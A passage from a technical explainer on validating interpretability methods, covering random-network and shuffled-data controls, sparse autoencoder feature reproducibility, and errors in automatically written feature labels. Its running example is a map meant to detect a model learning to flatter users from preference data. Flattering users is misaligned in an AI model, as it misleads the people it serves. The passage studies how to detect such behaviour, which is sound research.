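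A correction doesn't help with the second half of the demonstration. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the random network's activations, to predict whether a review was positive, and it did better than guessing. Random weights still turn "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different activations, and the probe can learn which ones go with good reviews. Its success therefore comes from differences between the words, not from anything the network has learned.

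### Testing against random networks

The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with randomised copies of it. Researchers run the same method on $B$ random networks and count how many score at least as well as the trained one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that match or beat the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 5/101, or about 0.05. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the test valid however few random networks there are, but using few networks limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 networks, $\hat{p}$ can't fall below 0.048.

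The researchers tried the test with 100 random networks on three tasks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. On identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The third task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, another small language model. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent each token. These embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered the figure to about 38% by the end of the network, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than that.

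A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the embeddings. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add.

### Several explanations for one computation

Some false findings would pass any comparison with random networks, because more than one explanation can fit the same trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

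Suppose researchers test an explanation by setting every unit outside it to zero. The explanations "$A$ alone", "$B$ alone" and "$A$ and $B$" all predict the right output for every input. Preferring the simplest explanation leaves a tie between the first two, and no fair rule can break it because the units are interchangeable.

Intervening on single units does distinguish the explanations. If the input is 0 and researchers force $A$ to be 1, the output is 1, whereas "$B$ alone" predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to be 1 rules out "$A$ alone" in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both units. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

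The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, often of something causal. Researchers should be able to state which questions the explanation is supposed to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest average error over those questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\,D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ \text{the explanation's answer to } q)\,\big]$$

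Here $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. If even the best has a large error, they have allowed the wrong kinds of explanation. They should also report the uncertainty in their estimates and compare those estimates with suitable random alternatives.

Backup routes also complicate negative controls. If a physics feature and a feature for enthusiastic users can each produce flattery, ablating the physics feature may change nothing. A researcher might then list the link from physics to flattery as absent and wrongly mark down a map that includes it. Random or shuffled data with no planted link gives firmer grounds for calling a link absent than an ablation that has no effect.

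### SAEs on random transformers

The features in a map come from an SAE, so one natural negative control is to train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with language models from the Pythia family that have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

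- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with random weights throughout, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- a copy with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings;
- the original model as it was before training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never looks the same twice.

The last version was a control that should score no better than chance on interpretability. Heap and colleagues had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe each of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The same model then used the descriptions to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a text. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

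For the largest model in the study, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control was near chance. A second test, of whether a whole text activated the feature, gave similar results. In many settings, measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the activations also did not distinguish trained from random networks. The interpretability scores showed a clearer difference between trained and randomised versions of the smallest models.

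One measure did separate them. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activity was spread across different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "goblin" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

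The noise control had high entropy at every layer, because its tokens had no consistent representation and its features therefore responded to many of them. High entropy alone is therefore not evidence of abstraction. It is informative only alongside a measure on which the noise control scores poorly, such as the accuracy of the descriptions.

The results suggest that random networks can produce describable features because text already consists of recurring words, and random layers largely preserve the differences between them. An SAE can then find a feature for "goblin" even if the network has learned nothing about goblins. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs trained on real models find nothing more than this. They tested only one family of models, and they cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and models trained on chess games in which trained networks clearly did better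 than random ones.

A random network would be an odd negative control for a map of preference data, because a map built from its features might still find real links. If the chosen responses to recipe requests mention goblins, for example, the map might well report that link. Comparing this map with one built from the trained model's features would show whether finding the links requires anything the model learned, much as a comparison with word counts would. Researchers have to randomise the data to find out how many of a map's links are false.

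### Random features in a trained model

Another negative control keeps the trained network and makes the features random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the feature directions. Another fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each feature. The third let the feature directions move only slightly.

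On standard tests, the partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions matched features, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well a few features could identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit facts inside the model. Makelov and colleagues had found a similar result for general-purpose SAEs on the IOI task.

The third version is only partly random, because its features could still learn a great deal. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third version's good scores are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than those of the two stricter versions.

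Korznikov and colleagues also ran, in effect, a positive control. They made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200, some common and some rare, and checked which directions an SAE recovered. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common, while explaining about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, the type that Bhalla and colleagues use, was one of these three. The fourth type recovered 43%. If real activations resemble the artificial ones, a map could lack features for the rare properties that make unexpected links interesting.

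### Evidence that SAE features are better than random ones

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) found that SAE features do pass a test of whether their separate effects add up. If removing one feature lowers the model's preference for the correct verb by 2 and removing another lowers it by 1, removing both should lower it by 3. A different result means that the features interact.

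For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at one position, removed random subsets of them and recorded how the output changed. They fitted an additive formula to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. They measured the share of the variation in behaviour that the formula failed to predict, so lower is better.

A negative control replaced the 16 features with mixtures of them that cover the same part of the activation and have the same sum. Suppose three features contribute (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). A matched rotation could replace them with (−1, 2, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (2, 2, −1), which also add up to (3, 3, 3). If SAEs had only found an important part of the activation, without dividing it up usefully, the mixtures should do just as well as the original features.

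Rotated features did worse than SAE features in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the formula failed to predict 2.2% of the variation with SAE features and 12.0% with rotated ones. The gap was tiny in other cases. When the same model compared two numbers, the formula missed 6.5% with SAE features and 6.6% with rotated ones, and the SAE features beat the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts. For indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma-3 4B, it missed 2.1% and 2.4%, respectively.

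In eight of nine comparisons, the effects of SAE features were closer to additive in a late layer than in an early one. The rotated control features also improved in eight of nine comparisons, so part of the trend must come from something other than cleaner SAE features, probably that less computation remains after a late layer. At any given layer, the effects of SAE features were still closer to additive than those of the rotated features.

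Some of that advantage could come from the rotation itself. In the example, keeping only the first mixture leaves the activation with a negative amount of the first feature, but SAE features are never negative. The model may respond less predictably to such unnatural activations. Even so, the result is good evidence that the division into features matters, which the aggregate scores in the two previous studies couldn't show. This control doesn't test whether the features have the right labels or whether the links between them are real.

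### Do retrained SAEs find the same features?

A real link should ideally reappear with another SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) later studied how this depends on the amount of training data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million.

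They paired each feature in the smaller run with one in the larger run, matching the encoder's directions and the decoder's directions separately. A feature counted as shared only if both methods chose the same partner and both similarities exceeded 0.7. These are the results for two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
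|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Two features can be matched across runs and still respond to unrelated text. In one pair with medium similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. Reconstructions from the smaller runs were often nearly as good as those from the largest, so an SAE can reconstruct well without learning a reproducible set of features.

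Suppose that two SAEs share 29% of their features and that a map links single features. If the two ends of a link are independent, only about 8% of links (0.29 × 0.29) would have both ends in both SAEs. The other 92% could still be correct, because the second SAE may divide the same properties differently. Ghosh and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that unstable features tend to fall into groups that together cover the same part of the activation in each training run. Clusters of features, like those in Dolci's map, may therefore be more reproducible than single features. The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't test clusters, and because it varies the amount of data, it can't give the rate at which two full-size runs would agree.

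To test a particular link, researchers could train a second SAE, build a new map and check whether it links similar prompts to similar changes in the responses. They should compare the underlying texts, since the features will be numbered differently and may have different labels.

### Two null tests for a map of preferences

Researchers use random networks and random features to test a map's components. To test its links, they need data in which any link must be due to chance. For a map built from preference data, they can make such data in two ways.

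The first control is to shuffle the prompts, so that each pair of chosen and rejected responses is matched with a randomly selected prompt. In the prompt-conditioned pipeline, this means reordering only the rows of the prompt table. Shuffling removes only the connection between prompt and preference. It preserves the relationships among response features and general tendencies, such as chosen responses being longer. The clusters can stay the same because the pipeline forms prompt clusters and response clusters separately.

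Shuffling the prompts doesn't work as a control for the feature-conditioned pipeline. The pipeline calculates its links only from activity recorded on the responses, so the map would be identical.

The second test works for both pipelines. For each pair, researchers flip a coin to decide whether to swap the chosen and rejected responses. The texts stay the same, and so do the data clusters, since the pipeline forms the clusters from a sum that does not depend on which response was chosen. But the labels "chosen" and "rejected" no longer carry any information.

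Suppose a data cluster contains four pairs, each with a signed refusal score of +0.5, and the average outside it is zero. Random swaps give 16 equally likely patterns of signs, only one of which has an average as high as the real 0.5. The chance of such a result without any preference is 1 in 16, or about 6%. With 400 pairs, there are too many patterns to list, so researchers would sample a few hundred at random.

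Swapping or shuffling responses one pair at a time can make the test too lenient if the dataset contains near-copies. Suppose a cluster of 200 pairs consists of 20 distinct pairs with 10 copies of each. It contains only 20 pairs' worth of information, but swapping each pair independently counts it as 200. The standard deviation of the random scores is then about 3.2 times too small, so a result with a true $z$ of about 1 appears to have a $z$ of 3.2. Swapping all copies of a pair together fixes this.

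Both tests need little compute because they reuse the recorded feature activity instead of running the language model again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its proposals, on the grounds that such work generates hypotheses and doesn't test them. Bhalla and colleagues also present their links as hypotheses. An estimate of how many are noise would still help researchers decide whether to follow them up.

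### Estimating the share of false links

Suppose 1,000 links pass the threshold on the real data. After shuffling, an average of 200 pass. All of the links in the shuffled data are false, so about 200 of the original 1,000 are probably false as well:

$$\frac{200}{1{,}000} = 20\%$$

This slightly overstates the problem, because some of the possible links in the real data are genuine and can't be false positives. It is also an average, and because links share features and examples, one shuffle might produce 50 false links and another 500. Researchers should therefore use many shuffles and report the spread.

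The share of reported links that are false is different from the false positive rate. If the map has 400,000 possible links, reporting 200 false ones gives a false positive rate of about 0.05%. A fifth of the reported links can still be false at that rate, because few of the possible links are real.

The estimate doesn't identify which links are false. Researchers could compare each link with its own scores in 100 shuffles, but the lowest possible $\hat{p}$ would then be 1/101, and about 4,000 of 400,000 absent links would reach it by chance. A stricter method is to record the highest score in each shuffled map. A link in the real map that scores above this maximum in at least 95% of shuffles is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the size of the map.

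Raising the threshold usually lowers the share of false links. If 400 links pass on the real data at a higher threshold and 8 pass on average after shuffling, the estimated share is 2%. But a higher threshold also rejects more real links, so researchers should check how many known links the map still recovers.

### Why agreement between two halves is a weak test

Bhalla and colleagues use a different safeguard in the feature-conditioned pipeline. They require each link to have the same sign in both halves of the data. If a link is absent, its sign in each half is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the two signs match by chance half the time. This test alone therefore has a false positive rate of 50%. If all 416,768 possible links were absent, about 208,000 would pass.

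It does even less for the links that people are likely to look at. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the scores in two equal, independent halves. The score on the full data is then approximately $z = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Define $w = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which measures the disagreement between the halves. Multiplying out gives

$$z_1 z_2 = \frac{z^2 - w^2}{2}$$

so the signs differ only when $w$ is further from zero than $z$. For an absent link, $w$ is standard normal noise that is independent of $z$. If the overall score happens to be 2, the signs differ only about 5% of the time, so 95% of such links pass. At an overall score of 3, 99.7% pass. The test removes half of all absent links, but most of those have scores near zero, and nobody would have reported them.

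Requiring a substantial effect in each half is much stricter. If both halves must reach a $z$ of 2 in the same direction, a link that doesn't exist passes with a probability of 2 × 0.0228², or about 0.1%. About 430 of the 416,768 would still pass. The pipeline's default ranking partly shares this strictness because it uses the smaller of the two differences, but it sets no threshold for passing.

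### What shuffling cannot remove

A link that is stronger than those in the shuffled data is probably not due to chance, but a confounder such as response length may explain it. Suppose the chosen response shifts towards flattery by 0.6 when it is much longer than the rejected one, only because a longer text has more chances to activate the feature, and does not shift otherwise. If 80% of physics prompts and 20% of other prompts have such pairs, the average shifts are 0.48 and 0.12. The map will show a difference of 0.36, although the subject of the prompt has no effect of its own.

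Bhalla and colleagues compare physics prompts with the rest of the data, which removes only the part of the length effect that all prompts share. An ordinary shuffle doesn't reveal the remaining length effect, because it also breaks the connection between physics and length. The shuffled difference is therefore about zero, and the real difference looks impressive even if length explains it.

A restricted shuffle can show whether response length explains the link. Researchers sort the pairs by how much longer the chosen response is, then shuffle prompts only among pairs with similar length differences. In the example, 80% of physics prompts would still have pairs with a much longer chosen response, and the shuffled difference would still average 0.36. Since the real link is no stronger than this, length accounts for all of it. The same method can control for topic. To test whether flattery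 depends on the user presenting their own idea, researchers could shuffle only among prompts about physics.

Researchers can control only for causes they have thought of and measured. They can also control for too much. If some responses are longer because they contain more praise, matching pairs by length removes part of the flattery the map was meant to find.

Shuffling does not detect a wrong label. If a cluster labelled "flattery" actually tracks exclamation marks, and the chosen responses to physics prompts contain more of them, the link will be stronger in the real data than in any shuffled version.

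## Errors in feature labels

People read a feature map through its labels, so a wrong label can turn a correct statistical result into a false statement about behaviour.

### How a model writes and tests a label

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand. EleutherAI, a research group that released open-source labelling software in 2024, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier automatic methods would have cost about $200,000.

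The software marks the tokens that activate a feature in each passage, then asks a language model what the passages have in common. In one of EleutherAI's examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which suggest a label such as "idioms". Labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

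A language model then tests whether the label predicts when the feature is active. There are several ways to do this:

| Method | What the model does with the label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's activity on every token of a text | Correlation with the real activity |
| Detection | Picks out the texts that activate the feature | Accuracy |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | Accuracy |
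| Generation | Writes new texts that fit the label | Share of the texts that activate the feature |

A label can score well and still be wrong. EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is just "the word 'stop'". EleutherAI's detection test uses 50 texts that activate the feature and 20 random texts that don't. All 50 contain "stop" and the random texts almost certainly don't, so the label gets everything right. But if only a tenth of the "stop"s in ordinary writing follow "don't" or "won't", the label predicts activity ten times as often as it occurs. If the 20 random texts were replaced with sentences such as "the bus stop is closed", the label would get all 20 wrong, and its average accuracy over the two groups would fall to 50%, no better than guessing.

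There are also no known correct labels to check feature labels against. *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing bad labels, notes that different labelling models often contradict each other about the same feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined cases in which a judge model had failed a new description of a feature for not matching the existing label. The new description was at fault in only about 27% of these cases. Poor existing labels accounted for 43.5%, mistakes by the judge for 11%, and features too rarely active to predict for 18%. These are shares of apparent failures, so they don't imply that 43.5% of all labels are poor, but they show that agreement with an existing label is a weak test of a new description.

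### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Labels often go wrong because of the texts the labelling model is given. EleutherAI found that labels written from only the most strongly activating texts were too narrow and predicted weaker activity badly, and that sampling from the whole range of activity worked better. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that 92% of the labels it examined described the feature's top examples at least partly, but that this did not make them reliable on other inputs. Some features were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the labelled concept.

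Other labels are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "web development instructions" that responded to material about the programming language Dart. Texts that a model wrote from this label did not activate the feature. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these two cases to demonstrate its own labelling method, so they do not indicate how common the error is.

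Even a label that fits every example can be too broad, because the feature may fail to activate on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write 10 more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

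Tian and colleagues first tested 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a model could predict their activity well from a label. But 82 of the 1,347 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. They conclude that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although 82 is only about 6% of the 1,347.

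The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. The comparison included real activating texts as positive controls and texts written for unrelated features as negative controls. People rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. They rated every negative control as unrelated or only weakly related. The failures therefore come mostly from the features rather than from bad imitations.

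Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, at between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with a million features compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000. One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training can reduce feature activity by using only the algebra feature on algebra texts, so the mathematics feature stays inactive on them. A larger dictionary probably has more narrow features that can absorb broader ones.

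These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues dropped rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The second rule alone removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. For BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, the type and size that Bhalla and colleagues used, average sensitivity on Gemma-2-2B was 0.98 with the second rule and 0.81 without it. Some of the difference comes from shortening the texts, so the true average sensitivity for a whole dictionary is hard to determine.

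Low sensitivity usually makes a link look weaker. If 40% of chosen responses to physics prompts contain flattery and 10% of the others do, a feature that detects half of all flattery is active on 20% and 5%, so the measured difference is 15 points instead of 30. Uneven sensitivity is worse because it can make a link appear where none exists. Suppose 20% of responses contain flattery whatever the prompt, but the feature detects 90% of compliments about ideas and 30% of compliments about writing. If all the flattery in responses to physics prompts is about ideas and all the flattery in essay feedback is about writing, the feature is active on 18% and 6% of responses. The difference in compliments about ideas is real, but with the feature labelled "flattery", the map would wrongly show that physics prompts get more flattery.

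### Labels that name a concept when the feature tracks words

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let's break this down". A feature that responds to those words will be more active on reasoning than on other text, so someone who compares the two might label it "reasoning". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether features found this way respond to anything more than the words.

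Researchers studied six open models in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens or short phrases into web text that contained no reasoning.

Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active when Ma, Liang and colleagues inserted the tokens. They inserted them in several ways and classified each feature by its strongest response, counting effects as small as a Cohen's $d$ of 0.2. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, 45 of the 100 features responded, but only 23 showed a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8). In the same test on one layer of the smaller Gemma-3-4B, 66 features showed a large effect.

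When the tokens did not activate a feature, the researchers searched for counterexamples. Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote non-reasoning passages that should activate it and paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples that should not. A passage counted if it activated the feature to at least half of its highest level on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5%. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early after finding three of each.

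None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". This is good evidence against labelling these features "reasoning", but the test is strict, and perhaps no feature for an abstract concept could pass ten rounds of adversarial search. Running the same search on a detector that people already trust would show whether anything can pass.

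Ma, Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect the problem. They model the activation for a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as "wait", and $g$ is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads over many other directions. The SAE's penalty on activity, $\lambda$, subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the strength of every direction and sets any that fall below zero to zero.

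Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 and the varied part has a total strength of 2, spread over 100 directions. Each direction then has a typical strength of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$. With $\lambda$ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5, so the cue survives at half strength. A varied direction survives only if it exceeds 2.5 times its typical strength, which happens about 1.2% of the time. On average, about one of the 100 survives, although together they were stronger than the cue. The model assumes a perfect dictionary with directions at right angles, so it shows how sparsity could favour cues but doesn't estimate how often this happens in a real SAE.

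Flattery probably has the same structure. People can flatter in countless ways, but the phrase "great question" recurs. A feature labelled "flattery" may track little more than that phrase, and so miss a reply that compares an amateur's theory to general relativity. Clusters of features could do better. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features one at a time, so their results don't rule out that many features represent reasoning together. But a cluster of twenty features that each track a stock phrase would still miss flattery that uses none of those phrases.

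### Labels that name when a feature is active but not what it causes

Some features can be understood only from their effects on the model's output. EleutherAI found one in Pythia-70M that was active on an apparently unrelated mix of function words and punctuation. A label based on those texts would be useless. The feature made "her", "she", "herself" and similar words more likely, so a good label would be "promotes female pronouns".

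A feature's activity can suggest a sensible label that fails to predict the feature's effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer". The texts that activated it most included openings such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, 12 times each, while steering with the feature at five strengths.

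| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature to +500 removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature produced them. The model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, pondering "the nature of thought". Most of these replies were poor text. Only 12 of 96 avoided repeating a five-word phrase and kept a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken output, which looks for words repeated in a row and very short replies, flagged none of the steered replies. Researchers who rely on that check could mistake damaged output for evidence of what a feature does.

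Steering against a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner text. At a strength of −200, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The replies were about as varied as normal. This is a weaker challenge to the label, because subtracting a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers. The label did not predict the "we" voice, but as with other steering results, this change may be little evidence of the feature's ordinary role.

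The Qwen label was doubtful from the start. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's top texts to two fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.7, both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts, which fits the philosopher's voice fairly well, and neither mentioned disclaimers. So an ordinary labelling mistake explains some of the gap between label and effect. Two other copies saw only the steered replies, which included recipes and car repairs, and both described introspective contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The original texts could not have shown this effect on unrelated topics.

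Labels for single features can also miss what the features do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer feature along with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Some recipes and instructions for changing a tyre turned into templates filled with invented codes, although the labels have no obvious connection to cooking or tyres. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations about as much, and none of 360 for five other sets of three features.

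Nobody knows how common such failures are. The researchers screened 50 features in Qwen for similar switches, and the only candidate turned out to be broken text. However, steering strong enough to change Qwen's style usually also degraded its writing. The screening rule also could not have detected even the original disclaimer case.

How much this error matters depends on the map. In a map of preference data, a label should describe the texts on which the feature is active, because the links are about those texts. In a causal map, the label should also describe the feature's effects. A label from a preference-data map can mislead someone who uses it to predict the effects of changing the model.

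### Accurate labels on features that steer badly

A label can correctly describe when a feature is active even if the feature is a poor way to control the model. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected a French trigger perfectly but almost never produced French when used for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a general pattern by training 90 SAEs across Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

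Each SAE received an interpretability score, based on how well a language model could predict features' activity from their labels, and a steering score. For the steering score, the researchers steered with 100 features, and a judge model rated whether each reply expressed the intended concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$), each from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean combines the ratings:

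$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A reply that ignores the instruction scores zero, even if it is fluent and on topic, so a feature cannot score well if it only makes the model talk about the feature's concept.

SAEs with better interpretability scores tended to steer better, but not reliably. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. These results compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE.

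Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. Interpretability had almost no correlation with the percentage gain in steering from this selection (−0.069, with an interval that includes zero). They take this as evidence that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best. But an SAE that steers badly before the selection has more room for a large percentage gain, so the result does not show how interpretability relates to the final steering scores.

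Even when a feature's label is accurate, it is a mistake to infer from the label that the feature is a useful control. Someone who finds a well-labelled flattery feature in a map and plans to turn it down still has to test whether that reduces flattery.

### Two labels, one link

Every link needs two labels, so errors add up. If each label is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of links. Exactly one label is wrong for 32% of links, and both are wrong for 4%. The share with two correct labels could be as high as 80% if errors tend to occur together, perhaps because the labelling model labels a whole subject poorly, or as low as 60% if they tend to occur on different links. Errors add up further over longer paths. With independent errors, all five labels on a path through five features would be right only 33% of the time.

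Label errors don't affect the statistics, so all the links could be real while more than a third have a misleading description. Chance also produces some false links. If 20% of the reported links are false and 64% of the real ones are correctly described, about 51% of the links on the map (0.8 × 0.64) are both real and correctly described.

A partly correct label can lead to the wrong fix. Suppose the prompt cluster labelled "speculative physics" actually tracks users who present their own ideas, and the dataset has 180 such prompts, 80 of them about physics. A developer who trusts the label and removes the physics prompts will leave the other 100, and the model may keep learning to flatter users who present ideas about other subjects, such as economics.

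### Why known links hide label errors

Someone checking whether a map links unsafe requests to refusals already knows what link to expect. If the response cluster is labelled "polite statements about limitations", they will probably accept it as refusal, which is correct if the examples are refusals. For an unexpected link, they can rely only on the label.

A labelling error can also be harmless in the known link but serious elsewhere. Suppose a cluster labelled "refusal" actually tracks the phrase "I can't". In replies to unsafe requests, that phrase nearly always begins a refusal, so the map recovers the known link and the label looks correct. But replies to recipe requests may include "I can't recommend this enough". If that sentence is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, the same map could wrongly show a preference for refusing to share recipes. The refusal link is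 a valid positive control for the statistics, but it tests the label only in a setting where the phrase and the concept coincide.

### Finding and correcting bad labels

A person or model who knows that a cluster is linked to unsafe requests will tend to see refusals in it. The labeller should therefore see examples from one cluster at a time, without its links or the labels of the clusters it is linked to. A second labeller can label the same cluster independently. Disagreement is a sign that a label may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because two language models may base their labels on the same obvious phrase.

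The next step is to test the label on texts that were not used to write it. Some should activate the feature weakly and others strongly, and all should come from the dataset that the map describes, since a label that works on web text may fail on chat replies. Real activating texts can serve as positive controls for the judge, and texts for unrelated clusters as negative controls, as in Tian and colleagues' study.

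Counterexamples can separate a concept from its usual words. For the refusal cluster, four kinds of reply are enough to start with:

| | Contains "I can't" | Doesn't contain "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | "I can't help with that." | "That's something I won't assist with." |
| **Doesn't refuse** | "I can't recommend this recipe enough." | "Start by chopping the onions." |

A cluster that tracks refusal should be active on both replies in the top row, while one that tracks the phrase should be active on both in the left column. An ordinary detection test misses this difference because its random texts mostly resemble the onion example, which contains neither a refusal nor the phrase.

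*SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent to propose several explanations for a feature, test them by running texts through the SAE, and revise them based on the results. Considering several explanations also helps with features that respond to more than one pattern, because any single short label for them would be wrong. The agent can still miss alternative explanations.

A label used to predict what a feature does should also describe the feature's effect on outputs. A quick first step is to multiply the feature's direction $d_i$ by $W_U$, the matrix that converts the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest values in $W_U d_i$. EleutherAI's labelling model identified the female pronouns this way. The calculation ignores what later layers do with the feature, so it is less informative for features in early layers.

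Steering tests the effect more fully, but it requires trying several strengths in both directions, comparing the results with those from random directions, and checking that the text is still varied and coherent. Wang and colleagues' measure of next-token confidence can help decide which features to test this way. Selecting features with it raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2, though the gain is probably somewhat overstated because they kept the best-performing subset of features for each SAE. The measure shows how strongly a feature affects the output but doesn't identify the effect, so it can't supply the label.

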